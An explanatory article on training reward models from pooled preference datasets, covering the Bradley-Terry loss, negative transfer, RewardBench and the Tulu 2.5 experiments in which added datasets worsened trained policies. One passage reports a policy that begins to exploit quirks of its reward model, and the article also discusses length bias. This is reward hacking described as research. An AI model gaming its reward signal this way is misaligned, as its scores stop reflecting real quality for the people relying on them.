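# When Adding Preference Datasets Makes a Reward Model Worse

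## What does it mean for a preference dataset to hurt a reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these scores to train a model toward the answers people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns to score from preference datasets, which are collections of prompts, each with two responses and a judgment of which is better. Many such datasets are public, and developers often train a reward model on several at once. Adding data often improves the reward model, as one would expect, but some teams have added a dataset and ended up with a reward model that picks the better response less often, or that produces a worse chatbot when used for training.

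### From a preference pair to a score

A preference dataset is made up of preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, a response that a labeller chose, and a response that the labeller rejected. The labeller may be a paid crowdworker, a crowd of voters on a website, or another language model. The data comes in pairs because people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to grade one accurately on an absolute scale (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Workflow*).

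To make a reward model, developers usually copy a trained language model and swap its final layer, which predicts the next word, for one that outputs a number. They then train the copy with the Bradley-Terry loss. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model behind it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality score r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

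P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The gap is 1.0, σ(1.0) is about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the labeller had picked the other response, the gap would be −1.0, σ(−1.0) would be about 0.27, and the loss would be 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Adding five points to both scores doesn't change the loss, which depends only on the gap.

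Training adjusts the network to lower the average of this loss over every pair in the training set. Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a force of 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.27 in the first case above and 0.73 in the second, so the pairs that contradict what the model has learned so far push hardest. If a training set holds the same comparison four times, three times with one verdict and once with the opposite verdict, the loss is lowest where σ(gap) equals 3/4, a gap of about 1.1. If all four verdicts agreed, the gap would keep widening for as long as training continued.

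### How the score reaches the language model

The simplest way to use a reward model on the language model being improved, called the policy, is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried this in *ULTRAFEEDBACK* with a reward model called UltraRM and a 13-billion-parameter chat model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers against those of an older OpenAI model, the chat model won 76.5% of comparisons with a single sample, 84.6% with the better of two and 91.5% with the best of sixteen.

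Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely the next time. A penalty keeps the policy from wandering too far from its starting point π₀, so the quantity PPO raises is

r(x, a) − η · log( π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) )

where x is the prompt, a the response, π the current policy and η the strength of the penalty. Cui and colleagues ran 80 rounds of this with 512 samples in each, and the policy's average win rate over three chat benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%.

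Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy still implies a reward, since one can score a response by how much more likely it is under that policy than under the starting model. Researchers can therefore test DPO models as reward models.

### Why builders pool sources

Human comparisons are expensive, and Dong and colleagues note that open-source groups usually cannot afford them. Public datasets are free to download, but each covers a limited range of uses. Cui and colleagues' dataset contains only single-turn exchanges, so for UltraRM they added multi-turn dialogues and, for long inputs, summarization comparisons. Companies that could pay for labels also pooled datasets. For the Llama 2 models, Touvron and colleagues at Meta (2023) combined roughly 1.5 million public comparisons with 1.4 million that the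 company had collected.

Four sources turn up again and again in the pools of these years.

Anthropic built HH-RLHF by having crowdworkers converse with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and choose between two replies at each step (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Workers asking for help picked the more helpful reply. Workers doing "red-teaming", or trying to provoke bad behaviour, picked the more harmful one, so anyone training a harmless model has to treat the reply these workers rejected as the preferred one.

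Each example in SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, is a post from one of 18 Reddit forums with two human-written comments. The preferred comment is the one that more Reddit users favoured.

Cui and colleagues' UltraFeedback dataset has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses drawn from a set of 17 language models. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

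HelpSteer also has up to four responses per prompt, all from one in-house language model, but human annotators graded them. They scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Reward model builders then turn these scores into preference pairs.

UltraRM was trained on 749,702 pairs: 340,025 from UltraFeedback, 198,556 from SHP, 118,263 from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 92,858 from OpenAI's summarization data. Its modified loss subtracts a margin of up to 1 from the gap when a source has graded scores, and nothing when a source has only rankings. With a margin of 0.5, the loss on the pair in the example above rises from 0.31 to 0.47. Two sources of the same size can therefore affect training by different amounts.

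Dong and colleagues assembled a larger and more varied pool for their project, RLHFlow. Besides the four sources above, it includes safety data (PKU-SafeRLHF), reasoning problems with correct and incorrect solutions (UltraInteract), coding tasks (CodeUltraFeedback), and three smaller sets.

| Source | Pairs | Prompts | Responses from | Judged by | Mean length in tokens, chosen / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
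| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 63,591 | language models | GPT-4 | 280 / 211 |
| UltraInteract | 161,927 | 76,086 | language models | GPT-4 | 397 / 417 |
| HH-RLHF | 115,396 | 115,092 | language models | people | 82 / 74 |
| SHP | 93,301 | 31,003 | people | people | 174 / 89 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,156 | 9,938 | language models | GPT-3.5 | 428 / 401 |
| HelpSteer | 37,131 | 8,592 | language models | people | 116 / 89 |
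| PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | 26,874 | 6,975 | language models | people | 70 / 75 |
| Capybara | 14,811 | 14,740 | language models | GPT-4 | 348 / 402 |
| OpenOrca | 6,926 | 6,791 | language models | GPT-4 | 165 / 261 |
| Argilla-Math | 2,418 | 2,352 | language models | GPT-4 | 277 / 265 |

The ten rows add up to 848,965 pairs. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) later trained their reward models on a version of this mixture in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, though they count eight datasets in it.

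Each source's share of this pool depends on whether one counts pairs or prompts. UltraFeedback supplies 40% of the pairs but only 19% of the prompts, because it has four graded responses per prompt, which yield up to six pairs. HH-RLHF supplies 14% of the pairs and 34% of the prompts. The sources also favour answers of different lengths. In SHP the chosen response is on average about twice as long as the rejected one, while in OpenOrca it is much shorter than the rejected one.

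Two datasets drawn from the same source can also differ. Cui and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both describe keeping only SHP pairs whose scores differ by more than a factor of two, with at most five pairs per post. Yet Cui and colleagues ended up with 198,556 pairs, and Dong and colleagues with 93,301. Dong and colleagues also cleaned their data further, but this removed only about a tenth of their whole pool, so it probably does not explain the difference by itself. A claim that adding SHP helped or hurt a reward model is therefore about the particular subset of SHP used.

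### Negative transfer

Transfer learning uses data from one task, the source, to improve performance on another, the target. It is called negative transfer when the source data makes performance on the target worse. Rosenstein and colleagues found in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2005) that transfer between tasks that are too dissimilar can lower performance. In *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2019), Wang and colleagues defined negative transfer precisely by comparing an algorithm's error on the target when it trains with the source data to its error when it trains without it.

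Carried over to reward models, the definition needs a base set B of preference pairs, a candidate source S, a training procedure A and a target test T. The source S causes negative transfer when

error on T after A trains on B and S together > error on T after A trains on B alone

Changing any letter in that line can change whether a dataset hurts. Wang and colleagues argue that the algorithm must be fixed, since a source can hurt under one training method and not under another. They also find that the result depends on how much good target data the builder already has.

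The target needs the most care, because the same data can be good for one target and terrible for another. Bai and colleagues report that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. A model trained on both kinds of comparison learned to judge both, so the remedy in that case was to add the missing kind of data.

A preference dataset causes negative transfer when adding it lowers the reward model's accuracy on the test the builder has named as the target. A smaller improvement than the builder hoped for doesn't count, and neither does lower accuracy on an unimportant test that isn't the target.

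### RewardBench, the usual target

In 2024 most open-source teams adopted RewardBench as a common target. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) introduced this benchmark. Each prompt comes with two responses, one of which people have verified as better. A reward model scores the two responses separately and gets the item right if it scores the better one higher. Random guessing gets 50%.

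The 2,985 items fall into four categories. Chat (358 items) has ordinary open-ended requests with a fairly clear gap in quality between answers. Chat Hard (456) has trick questions and polished answers to a question slightly different from the user's. Safety (740) tests whether the reward model prefers refusals when requests are dangerous and real answers when they only sound dangerous. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code and mathematics with buggy or wrong versions. A fifth group, Prior Sets, collects the test portions of older datasets, including SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness data. Lambert and colleagues give it half weight, partly because its labels are noisy. Disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on such sets to somewhere between 60% and 70%.

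The weighting alone can change a model's overall score. The RLHFlow reward model built on Llama 3 8B scored 99.4 on Chat, 65.1 on Chat Hard, 87.8 on Safety and 86.4 on Reasoning. Its overall score is 83.6 with Prior Sets included, while the plain average of the four categories is 84.7. Ye and colleagues report both figures in the same results table, on two rows with identical category scores. A reader comparing overall scores across papers could mistake that one-point gap for the effect of a dataset. A more serious problem is that a high RewardBench score does not guarantee a better policy.

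### Additive, single-source and filtered comparisons

An additive comparison applies the definition directly by training one model on a base set and another on the same set plus a source, with everything else equal, and testing both on the target. Cui and colleagues ran one with a 13-billion-parameter model, comparing a version trained on UltraFeedback alone with a version trained on the full UltraRM pool, which adds 410,000 pairs. Average accuracy over four human-labelled test sets rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. Almost all of the gain came on the three datasets that had been added to the training pool: 4.3 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data, 7.2 on OpenAI's summaries and 5.3 on SHP. On WebGPT, a question-answering set that contributed nothing to training, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%.

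Even a clean additive comparison leaves some questions unanswered. Cui and colleagues added three sources in one step, so one of them could have done harm that the others outweighed. An additive result also applies only to a given base set and size of addition, and a source that hurts when added to 50,000 pairs might be harmless when added to a million. Keeping everything else equal is also difficult. If the builder passes once through each training set, the larger one gets more training steps, but if the builder fixes the number of steps, the model trains on less of the base set. The comparison also measures the net effect without identifying its cause, which might be wrong labels, a mismatch with the target, or a large source crowding out a small good one.

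A single-source comparison trains a separate model on each source and ranks the results. It needs only one training run per source and no decision about the order in which to add sources, and it gives a fair idea of which source to start from. However, it cannot show how a source affects the model when combined with others. The helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues would each rank last on the other's test, yet the mixture of the two was the useful training set.

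Other studies compare a pool with a filtered subset of itself. Lambert and colleagues compare two DPO models, Zephyr-7B alpha and beta, which by their account differ only in how the builders filtered UltraFeedback. Alpha scored 91.6 on Chat and 74.3 on Safety, and beta scored 95.3 and 61.0. Lambert and colleagues link the Safety difference to the removal of refusals from the data. Such a comparison can show whether the removed pairs, taken together, helped or hurt on a given target. It provides little evidence about any whole source, since a filter usually takes some pairs from each and changes the proportions of what remains. If the builders chose the filter by watching the benchmark, some of the gain may also be an artefact of that choice.

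Many published comparisons fit none of these descriptions. Dong and colleagues compared a model trained on their large pool with one trained on an older, smaller pool, and Safety accuracy rose from 55.0% to 87.8%. However, the older model was built on Llama 2 13B and the newer one on Llama 3 8B. They credit both the stronger base model and the extra safety and reasoning data, but this comparison cannot separate the two contributions.

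### Where the harm appears

A dataset can lower a reward model's overall accuracy, but the average may hide where the loss occurred. Cui and colleagues relabelled the UltraFeedback part of their pool, replacing the average of GPT-4's four separate grades with a single overall grade, and left the other sources alone. They added no new source, but the effect resembles what a poor addition might do. Average accuracy over the four test sets fell only from 71.0% to 69.9%. Accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data did not change, while accuracy on WebGPT fell from 65.2% to 62.0% and accounted for about three quarters of the total loss.

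Category scores can also differ so much that their average means little. On RewardBench, UltraRM scored 54.3% on Safety, hardly better than guessing. It preferred the refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests, but scored 94.8% on requests that should be answered. This is weak evidence that any source in its pool was harmful, because the pool had no data aimed at safety, and that gap explains the result as well as a harmful source would.

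The damage may also go unnoticed until someone trains a policy. PPO and best-of-N both optimize for high reward model scores, which takes the policy far from the responses in the training pairs. Bai and colleagues split one dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against the first while tracking its score on the second. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first scored the policy higher than the second did, which means the policy had begun to exploit quirks specific to the first reward model.

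A bias toward longer answers is the best-known quirk of this kind. Dong and colleagues measured the correlation between reward and response length and found 0.19 for UltraRM and 0.06 for their own reward model. They suggest that the lower figure may come partly from Capybara, OpenOrca and UltraInteract, where the chosen answer tends to be the shorter one. This is reasonable but unproven, because the two reward models again have different base models. The remaining bias still seems to have affected the policy, whose answers were much longer after RLHF. The team then tested a version of the reward that subtracts a penalty for every token.

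## What happened when the Tulu 2.5 team added more datasets?

Tulu is a family of openly released language models. In June 2024, Hamish Ivison, Nathan Lambert and the rest of the Tulu 2.5 team published experiments that compared 14 preference datasets individually and also tested the effect of combining datasets. To test combining, they trained some reward models on UltraFeedback alone and others on UltraFeedback plus five more sources. The extra sources raised the RewardBench score by almost 19 points at one model size and by 0.3 at another. But policies trained with the combined-data reward models scored slightly lower on average than those trained with the UltraFeedback-only models, and the gap was wider on math.

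Lambert, who had also led the RewardBench project, explained the team's motive in *RLHF roundup*, an issue of his newsletter Interconnects. People in the industry had told him privately that PPO beats DPO by more than 5% on average, and the team wanted to see whether it could get similar results in the open. He also concluded that the choice between popular datasets usually matters more than the choice between DPO variants.

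### One policy per dataset

Every policy in the single-source comparison started from Tulu 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model built by training Llama 2 on example conversations. The team ran DPO on it with one source at a time and tested each result on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The overall score is the plain average of the six categories, so a six-point change in one category moves it by one point. Tulu 2 13B scored 56.8 before DPO.

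Several of the sources are new here. SHP-2 is a larger successor to SHP, and StackExchange similarly uses votes on question-and-answer websites. Chatbot Arena is a website where volunteers talk to two anonymous models at once and vote for the better reply. PRM800k holds human judgments of mathematical solutions. AlpacaFarm comes in two versions, one with human judges and one with GPT-4. Nectar, Orca Pairs and Capybara are synthetic, meaning language models produced the preference data. UltraFeedback appears twice, once with GPT-4's single overall grade for each response and once with the average of GPT-4's four separate grades, so the 14 entries cover 13 datasets.

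| Source | Type | Pairs | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, separate grades | synthetic | 60,908 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall grade | synthetic | 60,908 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | synthetic | 180,099 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
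| HH-RLHF | human | 158,530 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | human | 9,270 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | web | 500,000 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | synthetic | 7,563 | 46.4 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | synthetic | 12,859 | 46.0 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| SHP-2 | web | 500,000 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k | human | 6,949 | 46.6 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
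| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 judge | synthetic | 19,465 | 43.4 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human judges | human | 9,686 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | human | 20,465 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | human | 34,269 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

A dataset's size was a poor predictor of its place in this ranking. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, did as well as HH-RLHF, which has about 17 times as many. SHP-2 and StackExchange, the largest datasets at 500,000 pairs each, finished in the middle or lower. SHP-2 improved the average by only 0.1 because a 4.8-point loss in coding and smaller losses elsewhere nearly cancelled a 5.6-point gain in truthfulness.

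Most of the gains came in truthfulness and instruction following. Factual knowledge scores stayed within a point of the starting model's for every source, which the team took to mean that public preference data teaches style and chat skills better than it teaches facts. Reasoning scores moved a little more, ranging from 46.0 to 50.9, compared with 47.8 for the starting model.

The team also concluded that grading each aspect of a response separately and then averaging the grades works better than giving one overall judgment. The strongest evidence is the 0.7-point difference between the two UltraFeedback entries, which is in the same direction as the result of the relabelling test by Cui and colleagues. HelpSteer also uses separate grades, but its good result against HH-RLHF is weaker evidence because the two datasets also differ in prompts, responses and annotators.

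Lambert (2024) treated HH-RLHF as the baseline to beat and described it as "accepted to be noisy" in a July slide talk, *Fine-tuning a “good” model with PPO*. That was the common opinion of the dataset, and the experiment did not measure its label noise. HH-RLHF still raised the average by 1.3 points, and replacing it with UltraFeedback added another 2.9.

### The Chatbot Arena safety loss

The two Chatbot Arena sets hurt performance the most, and nearly all of the loss was in safety. The 2023 set cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, and the 2024 set cut it to 58.1. The safety score combines ToxiGen, which measures how readily a model writes toxic text about groups of people, with XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous.

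The team suggested that the volunteers on the site generally prefer more toxic replies. A milder possibility is that volunteers who ask a borderline question and get one refusal and one answer tend to vote for the answer, and a policy trained on many such votes would learn to refuse less. The category score is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The same votes helped the policy in other areas. Without safety, the 2023 set's average over the other five categories would be 52.2, against 49.8 for the starting model. It would rank fourth, just behind Nectar and the two versions of UltraFeedback. A builder whose policy needs no help with refusals, or who gets safety data elsewhere, might reasonably want the 2023 set. The 2024 set is less useful, since it also lowered the coding score by 7.4 points and its five-category average is only 50.2.

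### Does the ranking hold for reward models?

DPO trains the policy directly, so the ranking above does not strictly show how good a reward model each source would make. The team checked this for five sources by training a 13B reward model on each and then running PPO with it, using prompts from the same source. To keep the comparison fair and limit compute, they cut the larger sources to 60,908 pairs and reran DPO on the same reduced sets. Chatbot Arena kept its 20,465 pairs.

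| Source | Coding, DPO / PPO | Safety, DPO / PPO | Average, DPO / PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, separate grades | 45.9 / 47.7 | 91.9 / 91.8 | 61.0 / 62.2 |
| Nectar | 39.0 / 45.6 | 93.3 / 92.6 | 58.4 / 58.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.2 / 45.9 | 93.4 / 92.8 | 57.8 / 57.9 |
| StackExchange | 42.4 / 46.4 | 92.0 / 92.6 | 56.7 / 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 45.9 / 46.4 | 67.3 / 79.4 | 54.7 / 55.9 |

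The five sources rank in the same order under both methods, which is some evidence that the DPO ranking also reflects their value for reward models. PPO scored higher on average in every row, by 0.7 points overall, and the team found this difference statistically significant in a paired test.

But the amount of harm depended on the training method. StackExchange, Nectar and HH-RLHF all pushed coding below the starting model's 45.1 under DPO, while none of the five datasets did under PPO. The Chatbot Arena safety loss was 24.5 points with DPO and 12.4 with PPO. This supports Wang and colleagues' point about keeping the algorithm fixed. The team noticed that policies trained with PPO were far more likely to work through a maths problem step by step before answering, which may explain the reasoning gains.

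Comparing the reduced and full versions of each source also gives a rough idea of the effect of adding data from one source. Using the full set instead of 60,908 pairs raised the DPO average by 1.1 points for StackExchange, 0.8 for Nectar and 0.3 for HH-RLHF. The additional StackExchange pairs raised truthfulness from 56.2 to 67.4 but lowered coding from 42.4 to 39.6. Nectar's coding score, however, rose from 39.0 to 43.2 with the full set, so differences of a few points in a single category may be partly due to chance.

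### The six-source mix

For the additive comparison, the team chose strong sources from each type: UltraFeedback and Nectar from the synthetic group, HH-RLHF and HelpSteer from the human group, and StackExchange from the web group. They also added PRM800k for its mathematical data. UltraFeedback, Nectar, HH-RLHF and StackExchange contributed 60,908 pairs each, HelpSteer 9,270 and PRM800k 6,949, for a total of 259,851. UltraFeedback, the entire smaller training set, makes up only 23% of the mix, and PRM800k makes up under 3%.

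They then trained four reward models, one on UltraFeedback alone and one on the mix at each of two sizes, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. Since UltraFeedback was the best single source, this comparison tests whether adding the next-best sources helps, a question many builders face.

The team tested each reward model in three ways. They first evaluated it on RewardBench. They then tried best-of-N sampling, in which the starting model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked the response it scored highest. Every reward model picked from the same 16 responses, so any difference in the results came from the reward models' scores. They ran this test only on the benchmarks that need long written answers. Finally, they trained a 13B policy with PPO against each reward model, using prompts from UltraFeedback, and evaluated the policy on all 11 benchmarks.

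| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems. AlpacaEval 2 is a harder version of AlpacaEval that uses a stronger baseline model for comparison.

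### What the mix did to the reward models

At 13B, adding the extra sources raised the RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8 and improved best-of-16 by 1.4 points. These results alone would favor keeping all six sources.

At 70B the total rose only slightly, from 73.6 to 73.9, but the category scores changed much more. Safety rose by 19.6 points, while Chat Hard fell by 8.3 and Reasoning by 8.9, which together nearly canceled the Safety gain. By the definition of negative transfer, the mix hurt the 70B reward model if the target is Reasoning or Chat Hard and helped it if the target is Safety. Best-of-16 fell by half a point.

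HH-RLHF is the most likely cause of the safety gain, because it was built partly to teach harmlessness. None of UltraFeedback's four grades deals with dangerous requests. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because the team added all five sources at once.

The 13B mix reward model also beat the 70B one by 5.9 points, even though both had the same data. The team found the largest gap in Reasoning, mostly in its coding items. Without the extra sources, the 70B model was ahead by 12.6 points. Adding the five sources therefore improved the 13B model by almost 19 points and the 70B model by almost nothing. The effect of adding the same datasets may not carry over from one model size to another.

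### What the mix did to the policies

With the added datasets, the average after PPO fell from 62.2 to 61.6 with the 13B reward models and from 62.8 to 61.8 with the 70B ones. The 13B reward model trained on the mix had the best RewardBench score of the four, but the policy trained with it had the lowest average. The four averages span only 1.2 points, though, and all are well above the starting model's 56.8.

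One reason may be that the added sources improved the reward model where the policy had little left to learn. The starting policy already scored 91.8 on safety, so even a perfect score there would have added less than 1.4 points to the average. A reward model that judged refusals much better could therefore do little to raise the average.

The 70B policies differ more in individual skills than in their overall averages. When the mix replaced UltraFeedback, GSM8K fell from 58.0 to 51.5, while AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.7 to 31.6. GSM8K is one of two reasoning benchmarks, so its fall lowers the overall average by about 0.5 points. AlpacaEval 2 is one of three instruction-following benchmarks, and its rise adds back about 0.3. Some other benchmarks must have fallen too, since the overall average dropped by a full point.

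The AlpacaEval 2 gain is hard to trust. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the PPO models were "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" despite their high scores on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, and he warned against trusting the benchmark blindly. When the team ran PPO with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model for three passes over the prompts, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising, while scores on GSM8K peaked after one pass and scores on IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, peaked after half a pass.

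Like an overtrained policy, the 70B mix policy scores higher on AlpacaEval 2 and lower on GSM8K. The pooled reward model may have learned a standard of quality that was no worse but given larger gaps between its scores, which pushed the policy harder against the same penalty. This is speculation, but it is a reason to be careful about blaming the labels in the added sources. The team did find that the effect of the penalty's strength varied between reward models, and that the 70B UltraFeedback model worked well at lower penalties than the 13B one.

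### Did the prompts favour UltraFeedback?

The PPO runs above favor the UltraFeedback reward models because the policies trained on UltraFeedback prompts, the only prompts those reward models were trained on. The benefit of training a reward model on six sources might appear only when the policy is given a wider range of prompts.

PPO needs no preference labels for its prompts, so the team could combine the UltraFeedback prompts with 20,000 prompts related to maths and 20,000 related to code. They randomly cut the combined set to 60,908 prompts and repeated PPO on it with all four reward models. The table shows how the results changed each time the six-source reward model replaced the UltraFeedback one.

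| Reward model size | Prompts for PPO | GSM8K | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | UltraFeedback | 53.0 → 51.0 | 47.7 → 46.8 | 62.2 → 61.6 |
| 13B | mixed | 54.5 → 50.5 | 47.8 → 43.8 | 61.9 → 60.9 |
| 70B | UltraFeedback | 58.0 → 51.5 | 47.3 → 46.1 | 62.8 → 61.8 |
| 70B | mixed | 56.5 → 52.0 | 48.4 → 44.9 | 62.4 → 61.1 |

Every entry is a decrease. The six-source reward models still did worse with the wider prompts, and in coding the gap grew from about 1 point to about 4. This is evidence against the idea that the mix did worse only because the prompts came from UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback reward model may still have benefited from familiar prompts, since most of the prompts in the mixed set probably came from UltraFeedback too.

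The mixed prompts did not help the UltraFeedback reward models either. Any improvements on maths and coding were about a point or less, except for the 13B UltraFeedback model on GSM8K, and all four averages fell. The team attributed this to UltraFeedback prompts already being varied enough to include maths and code. Lambert called the attempt "messy" in his slides.

The larger pool did better in one narrower experiment, in which the team trained policies on 20,000 prompts from a single set, aiming only to raise GSM8K scores. When the prompts came from GSM8K's own training questions, both 70B reward models produced large gains, and the best policy went from 46% to 62%. The team concluded that large reward models trained on more data gain the most from prompts that closely match the test. With maths prompts from elsewhere, the 13B mix and the 70B UltraFeedback reward models both struggled.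 The added sources may therefore have had some value for mathematics that did not show up in the general-purpose runs.

Changing the prompts can also make results much worse, even without new preference data. When the team moved their recipe to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, the mixed prompts cut the average from 65.8 to 58.9, and reasoning fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The same change lowered the Llama 2 policy's average by 0.4 points. A team that changes its prompts and preference sources at the same time could easily blame the wrong one for a drop in scores.

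### The StackExchange guess

To explain the 70B result, the team guessed in a footnote that "the presence of noisy StackExchange data may harm the 70B model", since RewardBench's Reasoning category consists mainly of coding tasks. A larger network has more capacity to fit its training data, including the mistakes, so bad labels might harm the 70B model more than the 13B one.

The single-source comparison gives the guess some support. StackExchange lowered the coding score by 5.5 points under DPO, more than any other source except the 2024 Chatbot Arena set, and the loss was smaller when the policy was trained on fewer StackExchange pairs. Votes on a question-and-answer site also reward things other than correct code, such as answering early.

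However, the 13B reward model trained on StackExchange alone produced a policy that scored 46.4 in coding after PPO, above the starting model. Any problems with the StackExchange labels therefore did not stop a reward model of that size from being useful for code. The guess also doesn't explain the 8.3-point loss on Chat Hard, a category that isn't specific to programming. HH-RLHF, which already had a reputation for noise, supplied as many pairs as StackExchange.

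Training the 70B reward model again on the mix without StackExchange would show whether its Reasoning score recovers. The team published no such run, so StackExchange is only a plausible cause of the drop.

### How far the numbers can carry the conclusion

The team reported results from single runs, citing the computation that repeated runs would require. The policy averages have no error bars, so these results don't show how much a different random seed would have changed them. The mix and UltraFeedback differ by 0.6 to 1.3 points, which is small enough for that variation to matter.

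The GSM8K differences are bigger, but the test looks small. All nine GSM8K scores the team reported for the starting model and the eight policies end in .0 or .5, as they would if the test had 200 questions. The 6.5-point fall at 70B would then be 13 questions. With 200 questions, the difference between two scores near 55% has a standard error of about 5 points, or less if the two policies tend to miss the same questions, so this one comparison is weak evidence at best.

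The average fell in all four comparisons, which strengthens the case a little. If the mix made no difference and each comparison were an independent coin toss, that would happen about one time in sixteen. But the four comparisons use only two pairs of reward models, so an unlucky training run for one reward model would affect two of them. The extra sources do not appear to have improved the policies and probably made them slightly worse, mainly in maths and code.

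The design also limits what anyone can conclude about particular datasets. The team never added SHP-2 to the reward model mix, though its coding loss made it a natural candidate for a harmful dataset. They added HH-RLHF only together with four others. These results therefore don't show that adding either one alone to UltraFeedback would lower a reward model's accuracy. The team also left out the Chatbot Arena sets, which did the most harm under DPO.

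There is also no version of the mix cut to 60,908 pairs to separate the effect of having more pairs from the effect of having different ones. The mix changes both at once and reduces UltraFeedback's share of the training set to under a quarter.

Compute time explains much of this. A PPO run with a 13B policy and a 13B reward model took three days on a cluster of 256 of Google's TPU chips, and training the reward model took around ten hours. Removing the five added sources one at a time would have taken roughly fifteen more days on that cluster, for the 13B size alone and without repeat runs. Best-of-16 on fixed responses needs far less compute because it skips PPO, but the two can disagree. With the 13B mix, the best-of-16 score went up while the policy's average went down.

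In his slides, Lambert listed scaling up preference datasets among the things missing from open research, alongside simple baselines and better benchmarks. He did not conclude that open groups should use less data. His view is consistent with the team's results if the problem was the public sources available in 2024, but the results don't show whether it was. The team released the 70B six-source reward model, and the *Model Card for Tulu V2.5 70B RM* links to a policy trained with it. Anyone can score new test pairs with the released reward model, but finding out which source caused the losses would require training new reward models.

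## Do small curated datasets beat much larger pools?

In 2024, two reward models trained on small, carefully chosen datasets reached first place on the RewardBench leaderboard. NVIDIA's model, trained on about 10,000 prompts, led in June, and Skywork AI's, trained on about 80,000 pairs, led later that year. Both scored above models trained on several hundred thousand pairs, but most of the gain came from using different sources, so neither project showed that less data is better. When Skywork cut its dataset from 378,000 pairs to 80,000, its RewardBench score rose by only about one point.

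### How NVIDIA collected HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor to the first HelpSteer dataset, with 10,681 prompts and two responses to each. More than 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a website where ChatGPT users post their conversations. The team kept only what the users had written, removed prompts that were not in English or contained code, and sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics to sample evenly from each. Most of the responses came from NVIDIA's own models, which ranged from 8 billion to 340 billion parameters, and the rest came from the open model Mixtral and from human writers.

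At least three annotators graded each HelpSteer2 response from 0 to 4 on the five HelpSteer scales, whereas the first HelpSteer had only one annotator per response. If their helpfulness grades differed by more than 2 points, the team brought in two more annotators. Annotators also graded the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better answer would get a much higher grade.

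The team measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa. It equals 1 when two annotators always give the same grade and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance:

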